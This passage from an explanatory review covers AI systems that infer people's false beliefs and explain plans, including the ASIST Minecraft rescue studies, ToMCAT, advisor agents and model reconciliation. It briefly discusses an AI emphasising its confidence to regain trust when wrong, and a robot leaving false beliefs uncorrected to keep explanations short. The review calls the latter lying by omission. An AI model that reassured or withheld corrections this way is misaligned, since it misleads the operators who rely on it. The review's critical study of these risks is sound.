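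The aim of increasing trust is also questionable. Fernando and colleagues suggest that when the AI performs badly, it might offer reassurance or emphasise its confidence to recover the operator's trust. If its diagnosis is wrong, this would encourage overreliance. They recognise the danger of misplaced trust, however, and call for safeguards. Earlier experiments support some of the links between stress, workload and trust, but Fernando and colleagues leave building and evaluating the complete system to future work.

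### The objection to monitoring

Monitoring may be intrusive, and people may behave differently when they know a system is assessing them. Researchers don't agree on what counts as intrusive. Fernando and colleagues call physiological sensing non-intrusive because operators don't have to answer questions. Chen and colleagues consider it intrusive to interrupt operators with questions, but their alternative requires a skin sensor and a head-mounted eye tracker. Amazu and colleagues object that operators may find eye trackers and caps that record brain activity intrusive, and that such devices are unsuitable for daily work. Kolb and colleagues prefer outside observation to wearable devices.

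Amazu and colleagues propose using the logs that plants already keep. This avoids extra equipment but may be difficult. They mention a gas company where the way data was recorded made it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour.

Monitoring may change operators' behaviour even if it relies on logs. If opening more displays improved an operator's score, operators might open displays they didn't need. Monitoring conversations could do more harm. The Halden recordings were informative because crew members voiced their suspicions and disagreements, which they might do less freely if a system were judging their beliefs. None of these research teams compared monitored and unmonitored operators, so the size of the effect is unknown.

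## Finding a false belief in a simulated rescue team

The control-room models estimated how aware operators were, or how likely they were to fail, without identifying what they wrongly believed. In 2021 a team at the University of Arizona tried to identify one false belief among players of the video game Minecraft. Its software, ToMCAT, followed three players who had only 15 minutes to search a collapsed building for victims, and estimated which of them had received misleading information. The experimenters had planted the false belief, so they could check its estimates. But the players were volunteers from online forums and a university mailing list, not trained rescuers. The false belief was about the meaning of a marker, not the cause of a fault, and ToMCAT did not explain anything to the players.

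ToMCAT was part of Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Six research groups each built an agent to infer what team members knew and intended. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) lists the versions of Minecraft that ASIST built for its four studies. Huang (2023) cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a reason for such research, and imagines a system that could infer what the pilots believed was wrong and tell them how to diagnose the problem.

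### Two legends for the same markers

*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the programme's second study, which provided ToMCAT's data. In each of 64 teams, three players in different places searched the same virtual building. A regular victim was worth 10 points and a critical victim 50, but all three players had to come together to rescue a critical victim. Players could leave numbered blocks to show the others what they had found, and a legend on each player's screen explained the numbers. Two players received legend A and the third received legend B, but nobody told them that their legends might differ.

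| Marker | Legend A | Legend B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No victim here | Regular victim here |
| 2 | Regular victim here | No victim here |
| 3 | Critical victim here | Critical victim here |

Suppose a player with legend A finds a regular victim and leaves marker 2 at the door. The player with legend B thinks the room is empty and walks past. That player will also leave marker 2 outside empty rooms, which the others then waste time searching. In the experiment, the player with legend B counts as the one with the false belief only because more players have legend A.

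This is a version of the Sally and Anne test. To predict whether the player with legend B will enter a room, an observer has to use the meaning that player gives the marker, not the meaning intended by the player who placed it. The players could talk to each other, so a team might settle on one legend. A player who had received legend B might then place markers according to legend A.

### What the network infers

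Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, built ToMCAT as a dynamic Bayesian network that updates every second. It contains six kinds of variable:

- **F**, whether a victim is visible on a player's screen
- **P**, whether the player has perceived a victim
- **O**, the legend the player originally received
- **T**, the legend the team has adopted
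- **M**, the marker the player places, either 1 or 2
- **A**, which of the three players received legend B

The software observes only F and M, and infers the rest. It ignores marker 3, which means the same in both legends. For each player and each second t, the network multiplies three probabilities:

P(Mₜ | Pₜ₋₁, O, T) · P(Fₜ | Pₜ) · P(Pₜ | Pₜ₋₁)

The first term links the marker to the player's beliefs. Perception, original legend and team legend each have two possible values, and for each of the eight combinations, Soares and colleagues estimated from the recorded missions how likely a player is to place one marker rather than the other. The second term assumes that a player perceives any victim on the screen. The third term makes a perception last five seconds on average, so a player who places a marker long after passing a victim appears to be marking an empty place. Changing this duration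 to between three and ten seconds made little difference.

The variable A can take only three values, because the network assumes that exactly one player received legend B.

An example with invented numbers shows how a marker changes the estimate. It ignores the team legend and gives each player an initial one in three chance of holding legend B. Player 3 sees a regular victim and places marker 1, which has a probability of 0.8 under legend B and 0.1, by mistake, under legend A. The estimate that player 3 holds legend B rises from 33 to 80 per cent. Player 1 then sees a victim and places marker 2, which has a probability of 0.9 under legend A and 0.2 under legend B. The estimates become 2 per cent for player 1, 11 per cent for player 2 and 87 per cent for player 3, so player 1's marker raises the estimate for player 3 even though player 3 has done nothing new.

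The team legend weakens such inferences. If player 3 had placed marker 2 instead, player 3 might have received legend A, or might have received legend B and gone along with the others.

### How the estimate changed during one mission

Soares and colleagues trace one mission in which player 3 held legend B. Shortly after the first three minutes, player 1 placed marker 2 near some victims, following legend A. ToMCAT had little evidence about player 1 at this point. It attributed the marker to the team's adoption of legend A, and its estimate of player 1's own legend moved in the wrong direction. The estimate soon recovered as player 1 kept placing markers according to legend A.

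Meanwhile, player 3 was placing markers that fitted legend B. ToMCAT quickly identified player 3 as the one with the false belief and revised its estimates of that player's legend and the team's.

In another mission, where the players used many markers, ToMCAT came to assign a very high probability to the right answer, and Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent could have stepped in after about 200 seconds. In a third mission, the players placed few markers, and ToMCAT's estimates remained uncertain until almost the end. Player 3 then placed a marker that fitted legend A, which raised the estimated probability that player 1 was the one with legend B.

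### How often ToMCAT was right

The main test used the first missions of 52 teams. Soares and colleagues divided these missions into five groups and tested the network on each group after training it on the other four. Accuracy averaged 0.65 ± 0.17, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Each group contained only ten or eleven missions, so luck alone could explain most of the variation between groups. Over all 52 missions, the network was right about 34 times, where guessing would be right about 17 times. This is strong evidence that the markers carried some information about the players' legends.

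Three observers watched recordings of the remaining 12 teams' first missions and named the player they thought had legend B. They scored 0.33, equivalent to four right out of 12, which is no better than chance. ToMCAT's accuracy on the same missions was 0.41, or about five right. Someone guessing at random would get at least five right about 37 per cent of the time, so this test doesn't show that ToMCAT was better than the observers, or even better than chance. If ToMCAT's true accuracy were 0.65, it would get five or fewer right about 8 per cent of the time.

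Freeman and colleagues, by contrast, found that human observers outperformed all six ASIST agents on all four tasks across 24 missions, including working out which legend each player had. The two comparisons used different sets of missions and scored the observers differently. Soares and colleagues combined only the observers' final answers by vote and counted a mission as wrong if no single player got the most votes, whereas Freeman and colleagues averaged accuracy over three moments in each mission. These differences may explain part of the conflict.

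In Freeman and colleagues' evaluation, the agents came closer to matching the observers at predicting a team's final score than at inferring false beliefs or predicting the actions that follow from them. The agents' accuracy on the legends improved during a mission, as players placed more markers, but their accuracy at inferring which of three partial maps each player had received did not reliably improve. Other researchers in the programme found that players often didn't use their maps, so the players' behaviour may have revealed little about which map they had.

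In ASIST's first study, software agents had done better than human observers. Huang had 57 people play alone after different amounts of training, and asked observers and agents to infer which training each player had received. The observers were right 61.7 per cent of the time and three agents between 64 and 80 per cent, against 33 per cent for guessing. The agents had surveys and a complete log of events, while the observers had only video, so the comparison was partly between the data they had. Huang also suggests that the observers gave too much weight to what players said. One player said they would rescue a high-risk victim next, but then met a low-risk victim and rescued that one instead.

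### Silent players, private codes and unseen victims

ToMCAT mostly made mistakes about players who placed few markers or used them in their own way. One player used marker 2 to keep track of rooms where rubble needed clearing. No victims were nearby, so the markers looked like those of someone with legend B. Other players put down the wrong marker and immediately replaced it, but ToMCAT still counted the wrong marker as evidence.

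The assumption that players notice every victim on their screen also caused errors. If a player with legend A overlooks a victim in the corner of the screen and places marker 1, the player means "no victim here". ToMCAT assumes the player saw the victim, so it infers that the player thinks marker 1 means "regular victim". In the invented example, this would raise the estimated probability of legend B to 80 per cent, although the player had legend A. Ahrenbach's cockpit logic likewise couldn't distinguish a pilot who overlooked a reading from one who thought it was false.

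The answer key is also limited because it records which legend each player received, which may not be what the player still believed at the end. Soares and colleagues left out second missions because teams were likely to carry over a meaning they had agreed on in the first, which could make the original legends impossible to infer. But once the whole team uses the same meaning, it matters little who started with which legend.

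### What ToMCAT had been given in advance

The greatest difference from an emergency is that ToMCAT's designers specified in advance the kind of false belief it had to find. They built in both legends and the fact that exactly one player had legend B, a fact the human observers also knew. ToMCAT therefore chose among three possibilities, one of which had to be true.

If the agent had known only that each player held one of the two legends, it would have had eight combinations to consider. If a legend could have matched the three markers to the three meanings in any order, there would have been six possible legends per player and 216 combinations for the team. Even then, none of the combinations would have accounted for the player who marked rubble.

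Knowing that somebody must be wrong also makes weak evidence look strong. If only one team in ten in the invented example contained a player with legend B, then seeing player 3 place marker 1 beside a victim would raise the estimate that player 3 holds legend B to 22 per cent instead of 80. The most likely explanation would be that player 3 made a slip. An operator's assistant would be in this position, because most operators are right most of the time.

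Soares and colleagues acknowledge that in real life an agent may have to infer what kind of misinformation exists, but they consider it viable to intervene in missions where ToMCAT's confidence is high. Their results on the annotated missions are a reason for caution. They describe ToMCAT's accuracy there as reasonable except among predictions with more than 90 per cent confidence, which an advisor would be most inclined to act on. There were too few of these predictions to tell whether the problem was due to more than chance. ToMCAT also did not use what players said to each other, which might have been better evidence than the markers. These results date from 2021, and later systems could do better.

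### From observing to advising

In ASIST's third study, the agents could send messages. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, by Huang, Freeman and colleagues, describes the study as a test of whether agents could improve motivation, coordination and scores by using a model of the team to give or withhold advice. Each of the six agents advised some of the teams by text, while other teams had a human advisor or none. The players were a medic, an engineer and a transporter. They all had the same markers with the same meanings, so there was no swapped legend for an agent to correct.

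The University of Southern California's agent gave advice in a way far removed from inferring a belief. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues built it without any model of the building or the rescue task (*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, 2023). It took measures such as effort, trust and anxiety from other groups' software and used them to estimate how well the team was coordinating and supporting its members. It then chose the message with the highest expected benefit to teamwork. Pynadath and colleagues set the connections in the agent's model of teamwork by hand, using what they call "significant guesswork".

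The agent could send seven kinds of message. It could congratulate a player who had moved a victim, point out that someone was ignoring a teammate's requests, or suggest helping a player whose requests had piled up. It could remind the team that it was still early and worth exploring, or that it was late and time to stop. It could also ask an idle team whether something was wrong. Between missions, it could remind players of a time when one of them had been stuck for a long while.

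The other agents behaved differently. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, counted 2,067 messages in 232 missions and found that some agents concentrated on encouragement while others sent none. In *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by content and found that 30 per cent were encouragement. About 14 per cent stated what a player seemed to be thinking or to need, such as "it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim". Even these messages mostly concerned needs and intentions. None of the paper's examples corrects a player's false belief about the situation, as a message about the swapped markers would have done.

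### Did the advice help?

Teams that received more messages about what a player seemed to think or need had lower scores in their second mission (r = −0.286) and rescued fewer critical victims (r = −0.242). Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have interfered with the players' own understanding of one another, or repeated what they already knew. But when they measured these messages as a share of all the messages a team received, the correlation with the score almost disappeared (r = −0.076).

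Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) report in a companion paper, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, that scores were higher when more of the messages shared information (r = 0.322) or gave the mission's status (r = 0.252), and lower when more were encouragement (r = −0.241). One team received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

These correlations don't show how the messages affected the teams, because the agents chose their messages in response to the teams. An agent tells a player "you need some help" when the player is struggling, and a struggling team would score badly with or without the message. Similarly, a status report about many rescued victims goes to a team that has already rescued many. Bendell and colleagues also analysed each agent's teams separately and found mixed results. With one agent, for example, teams placed more markers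 when more of its messages described what a player seemed to think. They call their analysis exploratory and warn that it may include false positives.

Comparing the same team before and after a message has a similar problem. In 12 of 18 missions, ignored requests became less frequent after the Southern California agent pointed them out. But the agent sent this message to teams that were ignoring unusually many requests, and an unusually bad spell tends to improve by itself. The reminder to help players with many open requests was followed by fewer of them in only 2 of 20 missions. Researchers could have measured a message's effect by letting the agent decide when to send it and then withholding it at random half of the time.

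Comparisons between advisors are easier to interpret, but each advisor had only about 14 teams. The 13 teams with the Southern California agent had the lowest scores. Pynadath and colleagues point out that these teams had also done worse on tests of gaming skill before the missions, and that their agent intervened least. The agent ranked first on a measure of collective effort, ahead of the human advisor. Across the whole study, teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with none. The task may have given advisors little opportunity to help, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit.

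In *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) re-examined these recordings to find out why teams without an advisor did so well. They sorted 222 missions into eight clusters by the topics the players talked about, and ranked the clusters by average score. Of the 28 missions without an advisor, 16 fell into the three best clusters and 5 into the three worst. Of the missions with the Southern California agent, 9 fell into the three best and 13 into the three worst. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to end up without an advisor, and that the agents did not cause the other teams' lower scores.

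The clusters don't fully support this conclusion. The players' conversations took place while the advisors were already at work, so bad advice could have moved a team into a worse cluster. This is harder to dismiss because the same analysis found that every agent's teams changed clusters in a significantly different pattern from teams without an advisor. Two of the paper's authors also helped build the Southern California agent. The skill tests are better evidence that the teams were unequal, because the players took them before receiving any advice.

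Adam Fouse of Aptima says in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* that the agents' ability to supply the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". Aptima designed and evaluated the experiments with Arizona State University.

### From beliefs to conversation

Some later research uses the recordings to predict how well a team will do, without estimating what its members believe. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) uses transcripts of the players' speech and measures of the players and their teamwork, but not the game logs or the advisors' messages. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues use only transcripts. Their method identified the whole mission's cluster 47 per cent of the time from the first tenth of a conversation, and 90 per cent of the time from the first half. Always choosing the most common cluster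 would have been right about 16 per cent of the time.

An early warning of this kind could help an advisor decide which teams to watch. But the clusters account for only about a fifth of the variation in scores, and a team's cluster doesn't show whether anyone has misunderstood a marker. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, to describe the clusters. Before they told it the rankings, it labelled the worst one "Good Communication". They note that stronger models might do better.

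### When the observer also sees only part of the scene

ToMCAT received a complete record of what appeared on each player's screen. A robot in a real building would see only part of the scene and would have to infer a person's beliefs from that. In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) studied this problem using a computer game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. The person could see only a half-circle of the kitchen in front of them. The software used the same two maps as Kolb's later household robot, one of what the robot had seen and one of the person's beliefs.

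Here too, the robot made mistakes about the person because it couldn't see everything. In one case, the person put a plate down on a counter that was out of the robot's view. The robot's map still showed the person holding the plate, and so did its map of the person's beliefs, although the person knew the plate was on the counter.

Thirty participants played in four kitchens. Every 30 seconds the game paused for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups they could make. Kolb and Feigh then replayed the recordings, gave the robot 14 different fields of view, and compared the software's predictions with the participants' answers. On average, they matched roughly 50 to 75 per cent of the time. Narrowing the robot's view did not significantly reduce the agreement. But the robot always had the locations of its teammate and the appliances, and it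 started with a full list of ingredients, so it could often infer what it had missed.

Even with a full view of the kitchen, software that tracked what participants had seen predicted their answers about as well as software that assumed they knew everything would have. Kolb and Feigh explain that participants soon saw most of the changes that mattered but didn't always remember them. A record of what was in view can't represent forgetting, just as ToMCAT couldn't represent a player who overlooked a victim.

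Kolb and Feigh also compared handwritten rules with GPT-4, a now outdated language model, for answering the questions from the second map. The two methods did about equally well, but unlike the rules, a language model can take questions that a programmer hasn't anticipated.

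## Model reconciliation: explaining by correcting differences between two models

Once a system has found where its picture of a situation differs from a person's, it still has to decide which differences to mention. *Model reconciliation* is a method for doing this from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. In the usual scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander outside, in the operator's role, follows its progress on a map from before the disaster. The robot plans its route on an up-to-date map, so the route may look senseless to the commander. The explanation is a set of corrections to the commander's map that makes the robot's route look like the best one available. These corrections are tailored to the commander's false belief, but the method is given a model of that belief and doesn't infer it. The people who tried the method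 were non-experts playing a game, and they had no diagnosis of their own to defend.

### Two models and one plan

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, introduced the method. A planning model contains the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with what each action requires, changes and costs. The system has its own model, S, and an estimate of the person's model, H. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan that can't work in a model has an infinite cost there. The system chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model:

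C(π, S) = C\*(S)

The plan needs explaining if the person's model contains a cheaper one, so that C(π, H) > C\*(H). An explanation E is a set of changes to H, and it is *complete* if the plan is then optimal in the person's model too:

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

Each change to the operator's model, H, must make it match the system's model, S, on some point. The system therefore can't invent an obstacle, but it can leave some differences between the models unmentioned.

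A complete explanation shows why the system chose this plan over every other. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that if the person asks about one particular alternative, the system only has to show that its plan is better than that one. This may take fewer changes to the person's model.

The two models can differ about how things work as well as where they are. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm before driving, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. At Three Mile Island, telling the crew "the relief valve is open" would have corrected their view of the current situation, and telling them "a leak at the top of the pressurizer makes the level rise" would have corrected their view of how the plant behaves.

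### A corridor that is not clear

In an invented example, the robot can reach a trapped person by three routes.

| Route | Time | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 5 minutes | Clear | Full of rubble |
| East corridor | 7 minutes | Locked door, sound floor | Open door, collapsed floor |
| West corridor | 9 minutes | Clear | Clear |

The robot plans to go west, and the commander wonders why it doesn't take the north corridor. Their maps differ on three points: the rubble, the door and the floor. Telling the commander all three would be a complete explanation. The shortest complete explanation, called *minimally complete*, is "the north corridor is full of rubble". The commander already rules out the east corridor because of the locked door, so adding the rubble makes the west corridor the best route on the commander's map too.

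Then a firefighter radios that the east door is open. The east corridor now looks two minutes faster than the robot's route, so the explanation no longer justifies that route. A *monotonic* explanation remains complete whichever of the other differences the person learns about later. The shortest one here is "the north corridor is full of rubble and the east floor has collapsed", which rules out the east corridor whether or not the door is open.

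Monotonic explanations are preferable in an emergency because new facts arrive constantly and because a minimal explanation can be unsafe. After the minimal explanation, the commander still thinks the east floor is sound and might send someone across it after hearing that the door is open. The method selects facts that justify the robot's plan, and these may not include every fact that could save a life. Even a monotonic explanation protects only against differences between the two existing models, so it doesn't help if another ceiling falls and both maps become out of date.

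### Searching through models

To find the shortest complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model and tries sets of corrections in order of size:

1. With no corrections, the north corridor is best, so the plan still needs explaining.
2. Correcting only the door or only the floor leaves the north corridor best.
3. Correcting only the rubble makes the west corridor best, so the search stops.

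To find the shortest monotonic explanation, the search starts from the system's model and removes corrections. The explanation has to include both the rubble and the collapsed floor, because removing the first makes the north corridor look best and removing the second makes the east corridor look best. The robot can leave out the open door because the west corridor is best with or without that correction.

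Three differences give only eight possible models, but each further difference doubles the number, and the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for each model it checks. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on block-stacking problems, finding a minimal explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. They saved time by first trying corrections that affect the actions in either party's plan. The search for monotonic explanations can also skip some models, because if leaving out some corrections spoils the plan, leaving out those and more can't help. In four problems with 1,024 possible models each, this reduced the number examined to between 32 and 128.

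Minimal explanations are much shorter than a full list of differences in some tasks but not in others. With ten differences between the models, a minimal explanation contained two or three corrections for block-stacking and one or two for a planetary rover. In delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or all five.

### The 2018 study

In 2018 Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on people, in a technical report also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They first had students play the robot and explain 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. The 12 students who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference. Another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimal complete explanations. Because the instructions told everyone to mark map changes, the results don't show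 that people would explain this way unprompted. Many students also added explanations in their own words, such as comparisons with the cost of other routes.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw their own map, which they knew might differ from the robot's, and had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one or just a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could skip a map without penalty, or give up 5 points for an explanation. The explanation listed all the differences, the minimal complete set, or only those that affected the actions in the robot's plan. Players received $10 and up to $10 more for a high score.

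Players who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly, whichever type of explanation they received. Most players also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the corrections were always true, so the experiment doesn't show whether players would have noticed a false one. No group received a generic explanation for comparison. The published counts also add up to 447 routes, although 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen 324.

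Sreedharan and colleagues report that when a route was not the best on their own map, players failed to request an explanation about 40 per cent of the time. The 5-point deduction for an explanation probably didn't deter them. A correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so an explanation was worth requesting if it raised the chance of answering correctly by just over 7 percentage points. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the missing requests to the limits of people's reasoning. Players may not have noticed that their map offered a better route, or may have felt sure of their answer. An operator who is confident of a wrong diagnosis might not ask either, so a system for emergencies can't wait for a request before explaining itself.

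### When the commander's model is uncertain

In the study the researchers had drawn both maps and knew every difference between them. A real system would have several possible models of the commander, each with a probability. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works:

R(E) = Σ P(H), summed over every possible H in which E is complete

Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the commander thinks the east door is locked, and a 30 per cent chance that the commander knows it is open. Mentioning only the rubble then has a robustness of 0.7, because a commander who knows the door is open would prefer the east corridor. Also mentioning the collapsed floor raises the robustness to 1. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation that works in every possible model *conformant*. Such an explanation may tell people things they already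 know, like Mary's message that it rained and there is a hole in the roof.

Checking every possible model would be slow, so their algorithm checks only two extremes. The corridors that the commander might think are open are all open in the most permissive model and all closed in the most restrictive one. If the robot's route is the best in the permissive model and still possible in the restrictive one, it is the best in every model in between. With 16 possible models, this reduced the average search time from 936 to 292 seconds.

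The robot can also ask the commander whether they think the east door is locked. If they say yes, the robot needs to mention only the rubble; otherwise it also mentions the floor. In this example the question takes as long as mentioning the floor, so asking is worthwhile only when one answer settles several points. Asking also raises an ethical problem, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge. The robot keeps its explanation short by taking advantage of what the person doesn't know, which could count as lying by omission. Here the commander would have just stated a false belief, and the robot would not have corrected it.

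A faster version of the algorithm assumes what the person believes, finds an explanation that fits, and then checks those assumptions with the person. In tests on 30 problems, it found a first answer within 5 to 30 seconds, while conformant explanations took up to 29 minutes. For most problems, though, its questions and corrections together were longer than the conformant explanation.

The same calculation can find one explanation for several people with different maps. This would suit a crew like the one at Halden whose members disagreed about generator 2, because everyone would hear the same message, although some of them would hear corrections they didn't need.

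### Explaining a plan or choosing an expected one

Sometimes the robot can avoid a long explanation by doing what the commander expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and the explanation together. They minimise:

|E| + α · (C(π, S) − C\*(S))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the term in brackets is how much more the plan costs than the best one. The parameter α sets how many corrections the system would make to avoid one unit of extra cost. The plan must still work in the system's model and be optimal in the person's corrected model.

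In a demonstration with a real robot, the commander expected the robot to use a passage that was in fact blocked. The robot could take its best route, through openings left by collapsed walls, and make three corrections to the commander's model. It could also clear rubble on another route and make only one correction, that the expected passage was blocked. If clearing the rubble adds ten minutes, the number of corrections plus α times the delay in minutes is 3 for the best route and 1 + 10α for the other, so the robot should take and explain its best route whenever α is above 0.2.

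In the game with 27 players, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections on average, while compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one. Expected plans, which were already optimal on the player's map, cost 16 and needed none. If these were three options in one mission, the robot would choose the best plan when α is above 0.5, the expected plan when α is below about 0.13, and the compromise in between.

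Choosing a plan the person expects leaves their false belief in place, and that belief will cause trouble again if the next decision depends on it. In some emergencies, no acceptable plan matches what the person expects. The crew at Three Mile Island expected to cut the injection, but a system with the right diagnosis would have ruled that out because it endangered the core. The formula also gives every correction the same weight. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it omits the effort a person needs to understand the explanation and the plan. Vista's designers, by contrast, subtracted a penalty for reading time.

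### What the method assumes about people

In their tests on planning problems, the researchers created the person's model by deleting random parts of the system's model, so every false belief was a gap that a fact from the system's model could fill. Operators also have ideas that the system's designers never included in its model. At Halden, some crews attributed high radiation readings to "shine" from a neighbouring generator. If the system's model has no term for shine, its list of differences can't include that belief.

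The method also assumes that people find the best plan in their own model. In the 2018 study, when the robot's route was the best on the players' map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. They may have been cautious because they had been warned of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, but some may not have worked out which route was best. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing for people who find only a nearly optimal plan, or who compare a few of the best plans.

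Automated systems can struggle to find the best plan too. Power plants and aircraft are *hybrid systems*, in which continuous quantities such as pressure interact with valves and switches that are on or off. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. It also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. An operator short of time may only need to know that one plan works and that the obvious alternative doesn't.

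Finally, the algorithm assumes that the person accepts a correction as soon as the system makes it, and changes nothing else. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 60 people each. In one problem, participants were given the rule that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and then told of a worried person who could concentrate. Most changed the rule rather than doubt that the person was worried. In the third experiment, which replaced the general rules with specific cases, 67 per cent of the classified answers changed more beliefs than necessary. Where one change would have been enough, participants made between two and three on average.

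A commander who hears that the north corridor is full of rubble might likewise decide that the whole map is unreliable and doubt the west corridor too. The minimal explanation would then fail even though the commander believed it. These experiments used everyday topics and required participants to accept the new fact, so they don't show how often an operator would reject a correction.

### When the system is wrong

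The formulas have no term for the actual state of the world. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the robot's model need not be correct and that the robot can explain its decisions only in terms of that model. If the robot has mistaken thick smoke for rubble, "the north corridor is full of rubble" is still a complete, minimal explanation, and it replaces the commander's true belief with a false one.

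Even a good system can often be wrong when it corrects an operator, because the two are more likely to disagree when one of them has made a mistake. Suppose the robot's map is right about 90 per cent of corridors and the commander's about 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The robot is right and the commander wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent. The robot is right in only 69 per cent of their disagreements, so nearly a third of its corrections would be wrong.

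*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both the person's model and the robot's should be open to correction. When the person does something unexpected, the robot would ask why. A language model would then work out which facts are missing from the person's model or the robot's. If the person lacks a fact, the robot would supply it and ask the person to repeat it, to check that the message was received.

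In the proposed experiment, about hosting a dinner party, each side has correct but incomplete information, so they can reach the truth by pooling it. Pooling doesn't help if an operator's diagnosis contradicts the system's. The framework also counts reconciliation as finished when each side can predict what the other will do, so a crew and a system that shared a wrong diagnosis would meet that standard.

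*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that users can correct, which controls a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The system does not need a full model of the user, because the user's question reveals where the user and the robot disagree. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. The robot may not recognise that kind of object, may not have detected this cup, or may lack the skill to pick it up. Alternatively, some condition for the action may appear to be unmet.

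The user can accept the explanation or object to it. If the user insists that there is a cup the robot hasn't detected, the same model, which can also process images, searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the cup to its records on the user's word, and the user steers the arm to the cup to show its location. If the dispute is about the state of something, such as whether a drawer is open, the robot simply adopts the user's version.

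Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 recorded or staged situations. It correctly explained every failure to detect an object and 79 per cent of unmet conditions, and its advice for recovering from a failed detection was correct 78 per cent of the time. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92 per cent. The researchers have not yet run a user study.

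Deferring to the user makes sense when the user can see the drawer. At Three Mile Island, the crew could have objected that the relief valve was shut, and a system that deferred to them would have given up the right diagnosis. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) draws on studies of conversation to argue that people disagree about who is entitled to know something as well as about whether it is true. This suggests deciding whom to defer to separately for each fact, according to who has better access to it. The robot inside the building is the better source on rubble, and the commander on where other teams are working. Neither the crew nor a computer could see the relief valve, so both would have had to look for further evidence.

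Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* that the best way to resolve a "reasonable disagreement", in which a person and an AI both have grounds for their views, depends on how the person sees the AI. People who see it as a tool treat the disagreement as a technical matter of how to weigh the evidence, while people who see it as a teammate may take the disagreement personally, or trust the AI so much that they accept its mistakes. The researchers call their theory preliminary, but they suggest that in a technical disagreement each side can show how much weight it gives to each piece of evidence. At Three Mile Island, this would have revealed that the crew were relying on the water level.

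Matthews and colleagues also discuss compromise. Two parties can meet halfway on a probability, but often not on an action, since there is no midpoint between shutting down one engine and shutting down the other. The parties can still choose an action that is safe under both diagnoses, such as closing the block valve, or look for evidence that would settle the disagreement.

Whether to check before correcting someone depends on how likely that person is to be right. Suppose the robot can check the north corridor and return in two minutes. If the corridor is clear, the robot continues and arrives after 5 minutes; if not, it arrives by the west corridor after 11. Going straight west takes 9. Checking is faster on average if the chance that the north corridor is clear exceeds one third. On the robot's evidence alone that chance is 10 per cent, but the commander's disagreement raises it to 31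 per cent, just below the threshold. If the commander were right about 85 per cent of corridors instead of 80, the chance would be 39 per cent, and the robot should check the corridor before correcting the commander.

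## Experiments comparing tailored with generic explanations

In the 2018 study of model reconciliation, no group received a generic explanation, so the study couldn't show whether tailoring the corrections had helped. Three later experiments come closer to testing this. Their participants defused simulated bombs, recommended exercise to fictional people or told a robot which toy to pick up, and each system chose what to tell them based on an estimate of what people think. The participants were online volunteers, not trained operators, and they had no fault to diagnose and little or no time pressure.

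### Advice about simulated bombs

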